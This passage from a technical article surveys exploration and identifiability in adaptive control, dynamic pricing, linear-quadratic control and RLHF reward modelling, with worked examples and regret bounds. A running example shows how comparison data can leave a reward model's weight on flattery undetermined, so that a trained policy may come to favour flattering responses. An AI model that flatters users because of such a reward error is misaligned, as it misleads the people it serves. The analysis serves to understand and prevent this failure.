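Bursts can also occur for reasons other than poor excitation. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* analyzes a loop whose model omits a constant push of 0.9. The output settles exactly at its target of 1, but the parameter estimate settles at 2.4 instead of the true 1.5, because that error offsets the missing push only at that output level. If the estimator adapts too quickly, this resting point becomes unstable and the output bursts. The paper also shows that noise in the parameters alone can cause bursts.

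### Discarding old data

Engineers often give old measurements less weight so that the estimator can follow a changing system. With a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between zero and one, the update becomes

$$P_{t+1}^{-1} = \lambda P_t^{-1} + h_t h_t^{\top}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the estimator never discounts old data. Hovd and Bitmead point out that $P$ then approaches zero and the estimator effectively stops updating, so it can't follow even slow changes. At $\lambda < 1$ it continues to adapt, but its precision shrinks at every step in any direction without new data. With Hovd and Bitmead's value of $\lambda = 0.998$, 2,500 steps without new data in a direction multiply the variance there by about 150. The estimator then overreacts to the next measurement in that direction, however noisy it is.

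Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, call this "estimator windup" and propose a form of forgetting that prevents it. Hovd and Bitmead's remedy pulls the estimates toward fixed reference values, but only in directions where the inputs carry no information. This stops the drift without biasing the other estimates, but it adds no knowledge because the reference values are the engineer's guess.

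The standard RLHF loop fits each reward model to the whole dataset, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Training only on recent comparisons discards evidence about behavior the policy no longer produces. The new reward model can then score that behavior highly again, while still accurately predicting raters' choices on current responses.

### The information in a comparison

To apply the condition to preferences, suppose the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \theta\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a list of numerical features of a response. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) and *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) both obtain $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model. The unknown $\theta$ is then the weight vector of a new last layer.

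For a pair of responses, let $z = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot z)$, and the *preference information matrix* is

$$\mathcal{I}(\theta) = \sum_i \sigma'(\theta\cdot z_i)\; z_i z_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big).$$

The feature difference $z$ has replaced the input $h$. The extra factor $\sigma'$ is the variance of the rater's choice, coded as 0 or 1. With many comparisons, the errors in the estimated weights are approximately normal with covariance equal to the inverse of this matrix. Liu and colleagues proved that this remains true when an algorithm chooses each pair based on the earlier answers.

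The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix is the amount of information in the worst-covered direction. If raters' preferences stay fixed and developers keep every comparison, only the total information matters, so some batches can be uninformative. The stricter requirement that every window be informative matters when preferences change or old data drop out.

A comparison gives no information about a feature that both responses share, because the feature cancels out of $z$. This is harmless for features that depend only on the prompt, since they cannot affect which response is best. The missing information is a serious problem when the responses could have differed in the feature but did not. If the current policy opens every answer with a compliment, comparisons between its answers contain no evidence about whether raters like compliments. The KL penalty preserves some variation, but a strongly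 optimized policy may have little left.

Information also disappears when one response is so clearly better that the rater's choice is predictable. This is called saturation.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | σ′ | Comparisons needed to match one at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 38 |

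The last column assumes the same feature difference in every row. In practice, a large reward gap often comes from a large $z$, which enters the formula squared. For a single feature, $\sigma'(\theta z)\,z^2$ is largest at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls toward zero at much larger gaps because the sigmoid saturates. A fairly one-sided comparison can therefore provide more information than a near tie between two almost identical responses.

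Li and colleagues measured how severe saturation becomes using $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over the possible comparisons, which can grow exponentially with the size of the features and weights. While they trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $\kappa$ was about $172 \pm 85$. A value of 172 corresponds to a reward gap of about 5.1, which gives the higher-reward response a 99.4% chance of being chosen. Since $\kappa$ is a maximum, this describes only the most one-sided comparison.

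Because of saturation, the most consistent rater is not always the most informative, as Liu and colleagues prove. They give each rater a consistency $c$, so that the rater prefers $y_1$ with probability $\sigma(c\,\theta\cdot z)$ and the comparison contributes information $c^2\sigma'(c\,\theta\cdot z)\,zz^{\top}$. At a reward gap of 5, a rater with $c = 1$ almost always gives the expected answer. A rater with $c = 0.5$ sometimes errs, and the frequency of those errors helps to measure the gap, so this rater's comparison provides 2.6 times as much information. For near ties, the less consistent rater provides only a quarter as much information as the other. Developers would have to estimate each rater's consistency from earlier data to make this calculation.

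### Two features and 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a reward depends on helpfulness and flattery, and developers collect 1,000 comparisons. The responses in every pair differ by one unit of helpfulness, and the more helpful response is sometimes first and sometimes second. Both weights are small, so every choice is close to even and $\sigma'$ is about 0.25. The information about the helpfulness weight is $1{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 1^2 = 250$, which gives a standard error of $1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.06.

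What the data reveal about flattery depends on how it varies within the pairs:

| Flattery within pairs | Standard error, helpfulness | Standard error, flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Never differs | 0.06 | Undetermined |
| Differs by one unit in 5% of pairs, uncorrelated with helpfulness | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Differs by one unit in every pair, uncorrelated with helpfulness | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Differs by one unit in every pair, and favors the more helpful response in 97.5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
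| Differs by one unit in every pair, and always favors the more helpful response | Undetermined | Undetermined |

In the second row, only 50 pairs provide information about flattery, so the total is $50 \times 0.25 = 12.5$ and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{12.5} = 0.28$. If raters mildly dislike flattery, with a true weight of −0.3, the estimated weight will have the wrong sign about one time in seven. Reducing the error to 0.06 by collecting more data of the same kind would take 20,000 comparisons.

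The last two rows show why the condition concerns directions rather than individual features. In the last row, both features vary in every pair, but the data determine only the sum of their weights, so we can't tell whether raters are rewarding helpfulness, flattery or both. The same problem arises whenever two qualities, such as length and thoroughness, nearly always appear together.

An undetermined weight still has some value in the trained model. With plain gradient descent, each comparison moves $\theta$ along its $z$, so the weight on a feature that never differs keeps its initial value. Adding a penalty on large weights moves it toward zero. The penalty also makes the matrix invertible, which can wrongly suggest that the data determine every weight. Liu and colleagues use such a penalty early on to stabilize their calculations and remove it once the comparisons cover every direction.

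Optimizing the policy can amplify a small error in the reward model. With $\beta = 0.1$, overestimating the flattery weight by 0.28 multiplies the odds of a response with one extra unit of flattery by $e^{2.8}$, or about 16. If training leads the policy to responses with five extra units, the standard error of their predicted advantage is $5 \times 0.28 = 1.4$, even though no pair in the dataset differed by more than one unit.

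### Learning enough to choose well

Determining every weight may be unnecessary. The tank operator was mistaken but still regulated perfectly at the original target. Control theorists have proved more general results of this kind. *Classical Pole Placement Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) describes a controller that is exponentially stable without persistent excitation, provided the true parameters lie in a known bounded, convex set.

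Cai and Ydstie simulated a certainty-equivalent controller and a dual controller, both starting with the estimates $\hat a = 3$ and $\hat b = 6$. The certainty-equivalent controller pushed its inputs to their limits and caused a spike in the output, after which its estimates came close to the true values. When the noise averaged −0.1 instead of zero, its estimate of $b$ became negative and it lost control of the system. In both cases, the dual controller performed about as well as one that knew the true parameters, although its estimates never converged to them. This shows that good control is possible without full identification, but the result comes from a single two-parameter system and may not be typical.

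For RLHF, Li and colleagues prove a bound that separates these two goals. It concerns a policy trained on a fixed dataset. Up to logarithmic factors, the reward that this policy loses relative to the best one is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\;\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))] - v\,\big\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}}, \qquad \|u\|_{\mathcal{I}^{-1}} = \sqrt{u^{\top}\mathcal{I}^{-1}u}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $\pi^*$ is the policy that always gives the best response, and $v$ is a baseline set of features. Their version of $\mathcal{I}$ includes a small regularizing term. The norm measures uncertainty along one direction, from the baseline to the best policy's average features. In the example, if the best responses are one unit more helpful than the baseline and equally flattering, this uncertainty is about 0.06, even when the data contain almost no information about flattery.

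However, the bound applies to a pessimistic policy, which scores each option at the low end of the range consistent with the data. A certainty-equivalent policy, which maximizes the estimated reward, can still favor flattery because of a mistaken weight. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, the error in the estimated weights shrank as comparisons accumulated. The pessimistic policy improved, but the certainty-equivalent policy got no closer to the best policy.

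Liu and colleagues aim to cover all directions because, they argue, weak information in any of them may lead to incorrect rankings. Li and colleagues' bound shows that some of that coverage can be unnecessary. But developers don't know the best responses in advance, so they can't be sure which directions are safe to ignore. A learner that guesses wrong may settle on a bad decision and never collect the data that would correct it.

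Control theorists have begun to treat excitation as a quantity instead of a yes-or-no condition. Rantzer, in *Dual Control Revisited*, guarantees stability against unmodeled effects up to a limit proportional to the level of excitation, and notes that only the directions the input can influence matter. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Minimized Regret*, study a planner that offers incentives to players and must infer their preferences from their behavior. The planner explores by offering random incentives while the smallest eigenvalue is below a slowly rising threshold, and otherwise uses its current estimates. The proof that its average regret approaches zero assumes that the players settle into equilibrium after every offer and that the planner can observe the result.

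### What changes with a neural network

These calculations assume the features are fixed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that features may change during training, and Liu and colleagues say their theory applies most directly to a linear layer on top of a frozen model. When the whole network is trainable, the closest equivalent of $z$ is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards with respect to every parameter. The resulting matrix describes only small changes to the current network's parameters, and it changes as the network learns.

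Each comparison constrains the parameters in at most one direction, so 30,000 comparisons, the number in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, could in principle determine the weights on their 4,096 features but not the 8 billion parameters of the underlying model. Much of the remaining uncertainty is harmless, because many different parameter settings produce the same rewards. It matters in practice when networks that fit the comparisons equally well assign different rewards to the responses that the next policy will produce.

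When several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, pretraining, initialization and the optimizer determine which one the network learns. This can help the network generalize correctly. For example, if raters disliked flattery in essays, a network trained on those comparisons may also penalize flattery in code reviews, even without seeing any comparisons of code reviews. But it can just as easily generalize a mistaken pattern.

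A matrix built from fixed features can also look complete when an important feature is missing. If $\phi$ does not distinguish a real citation from an invented one, no direction in the matrix represents the difference, and the smallest eigenvalue does not reflect the omission. Liu and colleagues note that such a gap between the features and people's preferences can bias the estimated reward. More comparisons would then reduce the estimate's variance but would not remove the bias.

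## Can a learner that trusts its current estimate stop learning?

A certainty-equivalent learner can settle on a wrong estimate and then collect only data that agree with it. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, call this *incomplete learning*. The learner still acts at full strength, unlike a cautious controller that has turned off, and its data give no sign of the error. Pricing is the simplest example because the unknown demand curve can be a straight line.

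### A price that confirms a wrong belief

Suppose a shop sells $10 - p$ units a day at price $p$, plus random noise. Its average revenue is $p(10-p)$, which peaks at 25 a day when the price is 5. The seller doesn't know the demand line and estimates it from past sales. If the estimate is $12 - 1.5p$, the best price appears to be 4, with predicted sales of 6. True sales at that price also average $10 - 4 = 6$, so the seller has no reason to change the price and keeps earning an average of 24 a day instead of 25.

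It takes little bad luck to arrive at this belief. Suppose the seller first tried prices of 3 and 5, and noise of half a unit turned average sales of 7 and 5 into 7.5 and 4.5. The line through those two points is exactly $12 - 1.5p$. The seller now charges 4, which is the average of the two test prices, and sales at the average price have no effect on the estimated slope. They show ever more precisely how much the shop sells at 4, but not how sales respond to a different price. (Later noise would move the price slightly and create a little variation. Keskin and Zeevi warn that without a deliberate effort to vary prices, nothing guarantees that the estimates will converge to the truth.)

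The same thing can happen at any price between 0 and 10. For each one, there is exactly one linear belief that makes the price look best and also predicts its sales correctly:

| Price charged | Belief about demand | Sales, predicted and actual | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 − 4p | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 12 − 1.5p | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 10 − p (the truth) | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 4 − 0.25p | 2 | 16 |

### Proofs for dosing and pricing

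Anderson and Taylor studied a similar procedure in 1976 for problems such as adjusting a drug dose until a patient's response reaches a fixed target. A doctor fits a line to past doses and responses by least squares, gives the dose that would hit the target if the line were correct, and then refits. Their simulations suggested that this worked. But Lai and Robbins (1982) proved in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* that when the dose has upper and lower limits, it has a positive probability of converging to the wrong level for some true parameter values.

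den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, extended the proof to a seller facing linear demand with normal noise. They showed that, with positive probability, the seller charges the highest allowed price in every period from the third onward. They acknowledge that this probability may be very small, and that a real manager would simply raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can also settle between the limits, and that the final price is almost surely wrong. They also cite a proof by Chen and Hu that certainty equivalence does converge to the right input in a Bayesian version of Lai and Robbins's problem.

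A seller stuck at the wrong price loses the same amount on average each period, so regret grows in proportion to the number of periods $T$.

### The result for Markov chains

The same failure can occur in systems with many states. In a controlled Markov chain, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, considered a controller with a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one, $\alpha_0$. Each model $\alpha$ has an associated policy $\phi_\alpha$. At every step, the controller finds the model that makes the observed history most likely and takes the action its policy prescribes. They proved that the estimate converges to a model $\alpha^*$ for which

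$$P_{\alpha^*}\big(j \mid i, \phi_{\alpha^*}(i)\big) = P_{\alpha_0}\big(j \mid i, \phi_{\alpha^*}(i)\big) \quad \text{for all states } i, j.$$

The final model therefore predicts the next state correctly under the policy it induces, but it can be wrong about every action this policy never takes. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification.

Mandl showed in 1974 that certainty equivalence finds the true model under an "identifiability condition", which *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reviews. Roughly, the condition requires any two candidate models to make different predictions under every policy the controller could use. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) calls the condition highly restrictive and notes that it fails even for a multi-armed bandit, where a learner repeatedly chooses among several slot machines with unknown payoffs. It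 fails there because a learner who always plays one machine learns nothing about the others.

The equation also restricts which errors can last. Let $J(\alpha,\phi)$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\phi$ if model $\alpha$ is true, and suppose each $\phi_\alpha$ is the best policy for its model. Then, as *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2020) explains,

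$$J(\alpha^*, \phi_{\alpha^*}) = J(\alpha_0, \phi_{\alpha^*}) \le \max_{\phi} J(\alpha_0, \phi).$$

The left side is the most the learner believes it can earn, and the right side is the most it really could earn. A learner that has settled is therefore never too optimistic about the best achievable reward. The seller at a price of 4 expects to earn 24 when it could earn 25. A seller who believed that demand was $20 - 2p$ would charge 5, expect to sell 10 units, sell only 5, and revise the estimate. This asymmetry later motivated reward-biased estimation, which favors models with higher achievable rewards.

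### How much the price must vary

den Boer and Zwart's remedy, *controlled variance pricing*, keeps the certainty-equivalent price unless it is too close to the average of all earlier prices. In that case, the seller must choose a price outside a "taboo interval" around that average. The interval shrinks over time, so the price can still converge to the best one.

Keskin and Zeevi determined how quickly such variation can fade. They measure the information in past prices by their total squared spread,

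$$J_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} (p_s - \bar p_t)^2,$$

where $\bar p_t$ is the average price so far. The variance of the estimated slope is roughly proportional to $1/J_t$. In the shop, charging $p$ instead of 5 costs $(p-5)^2$ a day, so an estimate based on spread $J$ leads to a daily loss of order $1/J$. But if prices are to stay near 5, the spread itself is paid for in lost revenue, and $J$ can be no larger than roughly the total regret $R$. The loss over $T$ days is then at least of order $T/R$. Since this loss is part of $R$, the regret must be at least of order $\sqrt T$. Keskin and Zeevi proved that no pricing policy can guarantee a slower growth rate.

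They also proved that a policy comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit if it meets two conditions at every time $t$:

- The spread $J_t$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt t$.
- The squared differences between the prices charged and the certainty-equivalent prices add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt t$.

A seller can satisfy both by keeping the price at least $\kappa t^{-1/4}$ away from the average of past prices, for some constant $\kappa$, or by charging each of two fixed test prices about $\sqrt t$ times in the first $t$ periods. Testing in a constant fraction of periods fails because the cost of the tests grows in proportion to $T$.

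With $\kappa = 1$, the minimum distance falls to 0.1 by day 10,000. If the seller already knew the best price, keeping these distances would cost about $\sum_t t^{-1/2} \approx 2\sqrt{T} = 200$ over those 10,000 days. A seller stuck at a price of 4 loses 10,000 over the same period. Controlled variance pricing belongs to the same family of policies, and den Boer and Zwart bound its regret by $T^{1/2+\delta}$ for any $\delta > 0$.

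### Certainty equivalence with fading noise

Results from linear-quadratic control seem to support certainty equivalence. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) generalizes the tank to many states and inputs:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t.$$

The objective penalizes large inputs $u$ and deviations of the state $x$ from zero. The term $w$ is random noise. If $A$ and $B$ are known, the best rule is $u = Kx$ for a fixed matrix $K$. A certainty-equivalent controller calculates $K$ from the estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$.

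*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that if both estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, for small enough $\varepsilon$, this rule's excess loss per step over the best rule is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. The loss is flat near its minimum, so halving a small error cuts this bound to a quarter. An earlier robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which allows for errors in the model, had a guarantee proportional to $\varepsilon$, but that guarantee tolerates larger errors. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate.

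To keep learning, the controller adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each input. Over $T$ steps, the squared estimation error is of order $1/(\sigma^2T)$, and the noise itself costs about $\sigma^2$ per step. Up to constants, the regret is

$$T\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma^2 T} + T\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + T\sigma^2.$$

This is smallest at $\sigma^2 = T^{-1/2}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt T$. The noise then has typical size $T^{-1/4}$, the same rate as the seller's minimum distance. If the loss were proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, the best balance would give regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, regret would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

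Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt T$ rate in general, disproving a conjecture that logarithmic regret was possible. Their proof generalizes the earlier tank example, in which two systems look identical under the best rule. For any matrix $\Delta$ of the right size, replacing $A$ with $A - \Delta K$ and $B$ with $B + \Delta$ leaves $A + BK$ unchanged.

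For example, suppose the tank has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and the operator's penalty is $y^2$ for the error in the level plus $u^2$ for turning the valve. The best rule is then $u = -0.41y$. A tank with $a = 2.66$ and $b = 6$ behaves identically under that rule, but its best rule is $u = -0.43y$. To do well on both tanks, the operator has to deviate from $u = -0.41y$ and find out which tank they are running.

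Simchowitz and Foster also proved that certainty equivalence with fading Gaussian noise achieves the best possible rate, including its dependence on the numbers of states and inputs. The system's own noise $w$ is enough to estimate the combination $A + BK$, so the added noise is needed only for the remaining directions. Their algorithm starts from a controller known to keep the system stable and re-estimates the system at intervals that double in length.

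These results are consistent with the pricing results because the "naive" method includes deliberate exploration. In both problems, pure certainty equivalence can stop learning, and small deviations from it that shrink over time are enough to reach the $\sqrt T$ rate up to logarithmic factors.

### When the greedy action is informative

Whether certainty equivalence needs such deviations depends on what the learner can learn by taking the best action under a wrong estimate. Suppose the seller knows that demand at a price of zero is 10, and only the slope is unknown. A seller who believes demand is $10 - 1.5p$ charges 3.33 and expects to sell 5 units, but sells 6.67 on average. Every positive price provides information about the slope, so the seller can't get stuck. Keskin and Zeevi note that knowing demand at a price of zero makes the problem easy but unrealistic.

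Keskin and Zeevi consider it more realistic for the seller to know the average demand at a price that has been in use for years. A seller who knows that it sells 6 units at a price of 4, and believes the slope is −1.5, still charges 4 and learns nothing. But once the seller moves toward 5, each sale is at a price about one unit from the known one and provides information about the slope at no cost. The information then grows in proportion to $t$, the daily loss falls like $1/t$, and the total regret can be as low as order $\log T$. Reaching that rate still takes some deliberate price variation. In their simulation, the regret of pure certainty equivalence grew linearly.

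In other problems, wrong estimates can persist without doing harm. If the seller's goal were to sell exactly 5 units a day, any belief that correctly predicted 5 sales at the chosen price would have led to the right price. den Boer and Zwart use this difference to explain why a modified rule by Lai and Robbins achieves logarithmic regret for a fixed target, while pricing does not allow it. The best sales level in pricing is itself unknown. (The failure that Lai and Robbins proved for a fixed target occurs when the input gets stuck at a limit.)

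*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) shows that when some inputs are not penalized, certainty equivalence can have expected regret that grows only as a power of $\log T$, even if data collected under the best rule never determine all of $A$ and $B$. This can happen because a wrong estimate can still lead to the best rule. In the original tank example, where turning the valve is not penalized, the operator who mistook $a = 1$, $b = 2$ for $a = 3$, $b = 6$ still chose the best rule.

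A greedy action can also be informative at one estimate and nearly useless at another. Wang, Colin and colleagues, in *Revisiting Dynamic Programming for Exploration*, study a problem with one unknown $\theta$ in which the best input is $-\theta$ and the measurement is $\theta u$ plus noise of variance 1. Certainty equivalence uses $u = -\hat\theta$. When two steps remain, the best first input minimizes

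$$u^2 + 2\hat\theta u + \frac{P}{1 + P u^2},$$

where $P$ is the variance of the current belief and the last term is the variance after the measurement. Solving this for $P = 2$ and two of their starting estimates gives:

| Estimate | Certainty-equivalent input | Variance afterward | Best input | Variance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.96 | −0.76 | 0.93 |
| 5 | −5 | 0.04 | −5.01 | 0.04 |

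The greedy input already reveals almost everything when the estimate is 5, so there is no reason to probe. When the estimate is 0.1, the greedy input reveals almost nothing, and the best input is more than seven times as large.

### What an experiment costs

Fading noise works in pricing and LQR because a small deviation worsens performance only slightly and still provides useful information. A price that differs from the best one by 0.1 loses only 0.01 a day, and the slope it helps estimate applies to every price. Both advantages depend on the model. If demand dropped sharply above some price the seller had never tried, small variations around 4 would not reveal it.

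A learner choosing among slot machines can't try a small variation on its current choice. It can only test another machine by playing it, and if that machine is worse, it loses the full difference in payoff. Simchowitz and Foster note that adding random actions to a greedy policy gives a suboptimal regret rate in bandits and can take exponentially long in reinforcement learning problems with many separate states. For example, if a reward appears only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, uniformly random choices find it about once in a million attempts.

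RLHF resembles both kinds of problem. If the reward is linear in a response's features, comparisons between ordinary responses can help to score unusual ones, just as sales at 3.9 and 4.1 help to predict sales at 5. But an unusual response may differ from the policy's usual ones in many words at once, so small random changes may never produce it. Sampling from the policy supplies some randomness without added noise, and the KL penalty affects how much of it remains after training.

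## Does the KL penalty supply enough exploration by itself?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, make the strongest case that RLHF needs no deliberate exploration. They prove that the regret of a certainty-equivalent learner, which they call greedy, grows only logarithmically. Unlike the seller stuck at one price, this learner always acts somewhat randomly, because the KL penalty keeps it close to a random reference policy.

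### Why no response disappears

Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The exact solution to the RLHF objective changes the probability of a response by the factor

$$\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The numerator lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. The denominator $Z(x)$ is the average of that same quantity over the reference policy's responses, so it lies in the same range. Therefore

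$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}.$$

This holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1, including badly wrong ones. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 2.7, so a response that the reference policy gives 5% of the time still appears at least 1.8% of the time. If rewards span a range of $R$ instead of 1, the exponent becomes $R/\beta$.

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring response, and a greedy learner may never test the others.

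### The greedy algorithm

Wu and colleagues' algorithm follows the standard loop, with one comparison per round. The main difference is that each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference. Each new policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward. Sampling one response from the reference suits the proof because only reward differences affect the policy. The learner can therefore measure every reward relative to the reference's average, and each comparison tests a response against a sample from the reference.

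The proof combines two facts. The first is that small errors in the reward cost very little. Let $\pi^*$ now be the best policy under the penalty. By the identity behind the exact solution, the policy $\hat\pi$ that is optimal for the fitted reward $\hat r$ loses exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. This loss is flat around its minimum, and Wu and colleagues bound it by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\big],$$

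where $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for some mixture of the fitted and true rewards.

For example, take two equally good responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with $\beta = 1$. Overestimating the reward of one of them by 0.2 lowers the KL-regularized objective by 0.0050. Overestimating it by 0.1 lowers the objective by 0.0012, about a quarter as much. A learner with no penalty has to pick a single response and can lose as much reward as the whole error.

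The second fact is that the learner's data cover $\pi'$, even though $\pi'$ generated none of the responses. Both $\pi'$ and the policies that generated them are within a factor $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference, so they are within a factor $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other. The squared error under $\pi'$ is therefore at most $e^{2/\beta}$ times the squared error under the distribution of the collected data. The latter error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$.

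For the Bradley–Terry model, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = O\big(e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(NT/\delta)\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The *eluder dimension* $d$ measures how wrong a learner can still be about new pairs after fitting all the earlier ones. Only $d$ and the logarithm depend on $T$. Over a million rounds, $\log T$ is about 14, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

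This doesn't contradict the $\sqrt T$ limits for pricing and control, where every departure from the best action counts as a loss. In RLHF with a KL penalty, the best policy is itself random, so sampling a mediocre response as often as that policy would is not a loss.

### Earlier and later bounds

Other researchers had already found fast learning under a KL penalty, but they used deliberate exploration, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*. In 2023, Tiapkin and colleagues showed that a learner that only explores needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized value. Without a penalty, the number is usually proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. In 2025, Heyang Zhao and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound for a broad class of reward functions. Their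 algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses, and its bound grows linearly with $1/\beta$, not exponentially.

Wu and colleagues' contribution was to remove the bonus while accepting the exponential factor. This matters in practice because a bonus requires estimating uncertainty, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. They also cover preferences that no reward function can describe, such as cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The constant in their proof for this case contains $e^{9/\beta}$.

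Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, improve both results. For general preferences, they reduce the exponential factor to $e^{3/\beta}$. For the Bradley–Terry model, they replace the eluder dimension with another factor of $\log T$. They argue that every earlier policy is within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of $\pi'$, so the learner can use the average error over all earlier rounds, however complicated the class of reward functions is. But the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ remains.

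### Simulations with a few responses

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem with six fixed responses and prompts represented by five random numbers. At $\beta = 1$, the greedy learner's regret grew at nearly the same rate as the regret of two learners with exploration bonuses of different sizes, and ended slightly higher. Greedy learning also converged at $\beta = 1/2$ and $\beta = 1/3$. All three penalties are strong, so the results don't show what happens under weak ones.

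Wang and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 2 down to 0.0005 in an even smaller problem, with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. Over 5,000 rounds, the learner observed noisy rewards instead of comparisons. Greedy learning had much lower regret than a learner with a bonus under strong and moderate penalties, but higher regret under weak ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to greedy policies that concentrate on inferior responses and explore too little.

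### When only the top-ranked response counts

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that logarithmic regret understates how well greedy methods learn. That regret measures how quickly the whole random policy approaches the ideal one, but a team that uses its reward model to choose among candidate answers only needs the model to rank the best answer first. Kang measures the true reward lost by giving the response the reward model ranks first, and proves that the expected total loss stays below a constant no matter how many rounds are run.

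The proof requires a fixed reward gap between the best and second-best responses to almost every prompt, under every reward function in the class being fitted. With this gap, a reward function that ranks the wrong response first predicts raters' choices measurably worse than the true reward function does. The chance that such a function still fits best after $t$ comparisons falls exponentially with $t$, and the sum of those chances over all rounds is finite.

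In Kang's version of the algorithm, the current policy writes both responses, as in the standard loop. The bounded ratio again guarantees that informative pairs keep appearing, but this guarantee also weakens exponentially as $\beta$ falls. Kang's bound for pairs contains the factor $e^{8B/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after subtracting the reference policy's average reward. With a reward range of 1, $B$ is at least 1/2, so at $\beta = 0.02$ the factor is at least $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$.

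A fixed gap is also hard to imagine for ordinary text, because moving a comma in the best answer usually produces one almost as good. Kang interprets the condition as a difference large enough for users to notice. That is reasonable if near-identical texts count as one response, but they are separate responses in the theorem.

Kang's simulation reused Wu and colleagues' setup at the same three values of $\beta$, with 50 runs of 200 rounds each. The loss from the top-ranked response fell almost to zero before round 100. Kang had chosen a problem where the best response's reward exceeded the second best's by at least 0.27 for every prompt and by 1.90 on average. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class still violated the gap condition, because it included a reward function that scores every response equally. At $\beta = 1/3$, a lead of 1.90 makes the best response about 300 times as likely as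 the second best, so greedy learning worked even with a fairly concentrated policy. But the reference gave each of the six responses equal probability, so the learner never had to discover a rare one.

### The guarantee at a practical penalty

At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.01 to 0.02, the exponential factors become enormous:

| β | Bound on the change in a response's probability, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Ratio between two policies, $e^{2/\beta}$ |
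|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | $4.9 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 0.02 | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

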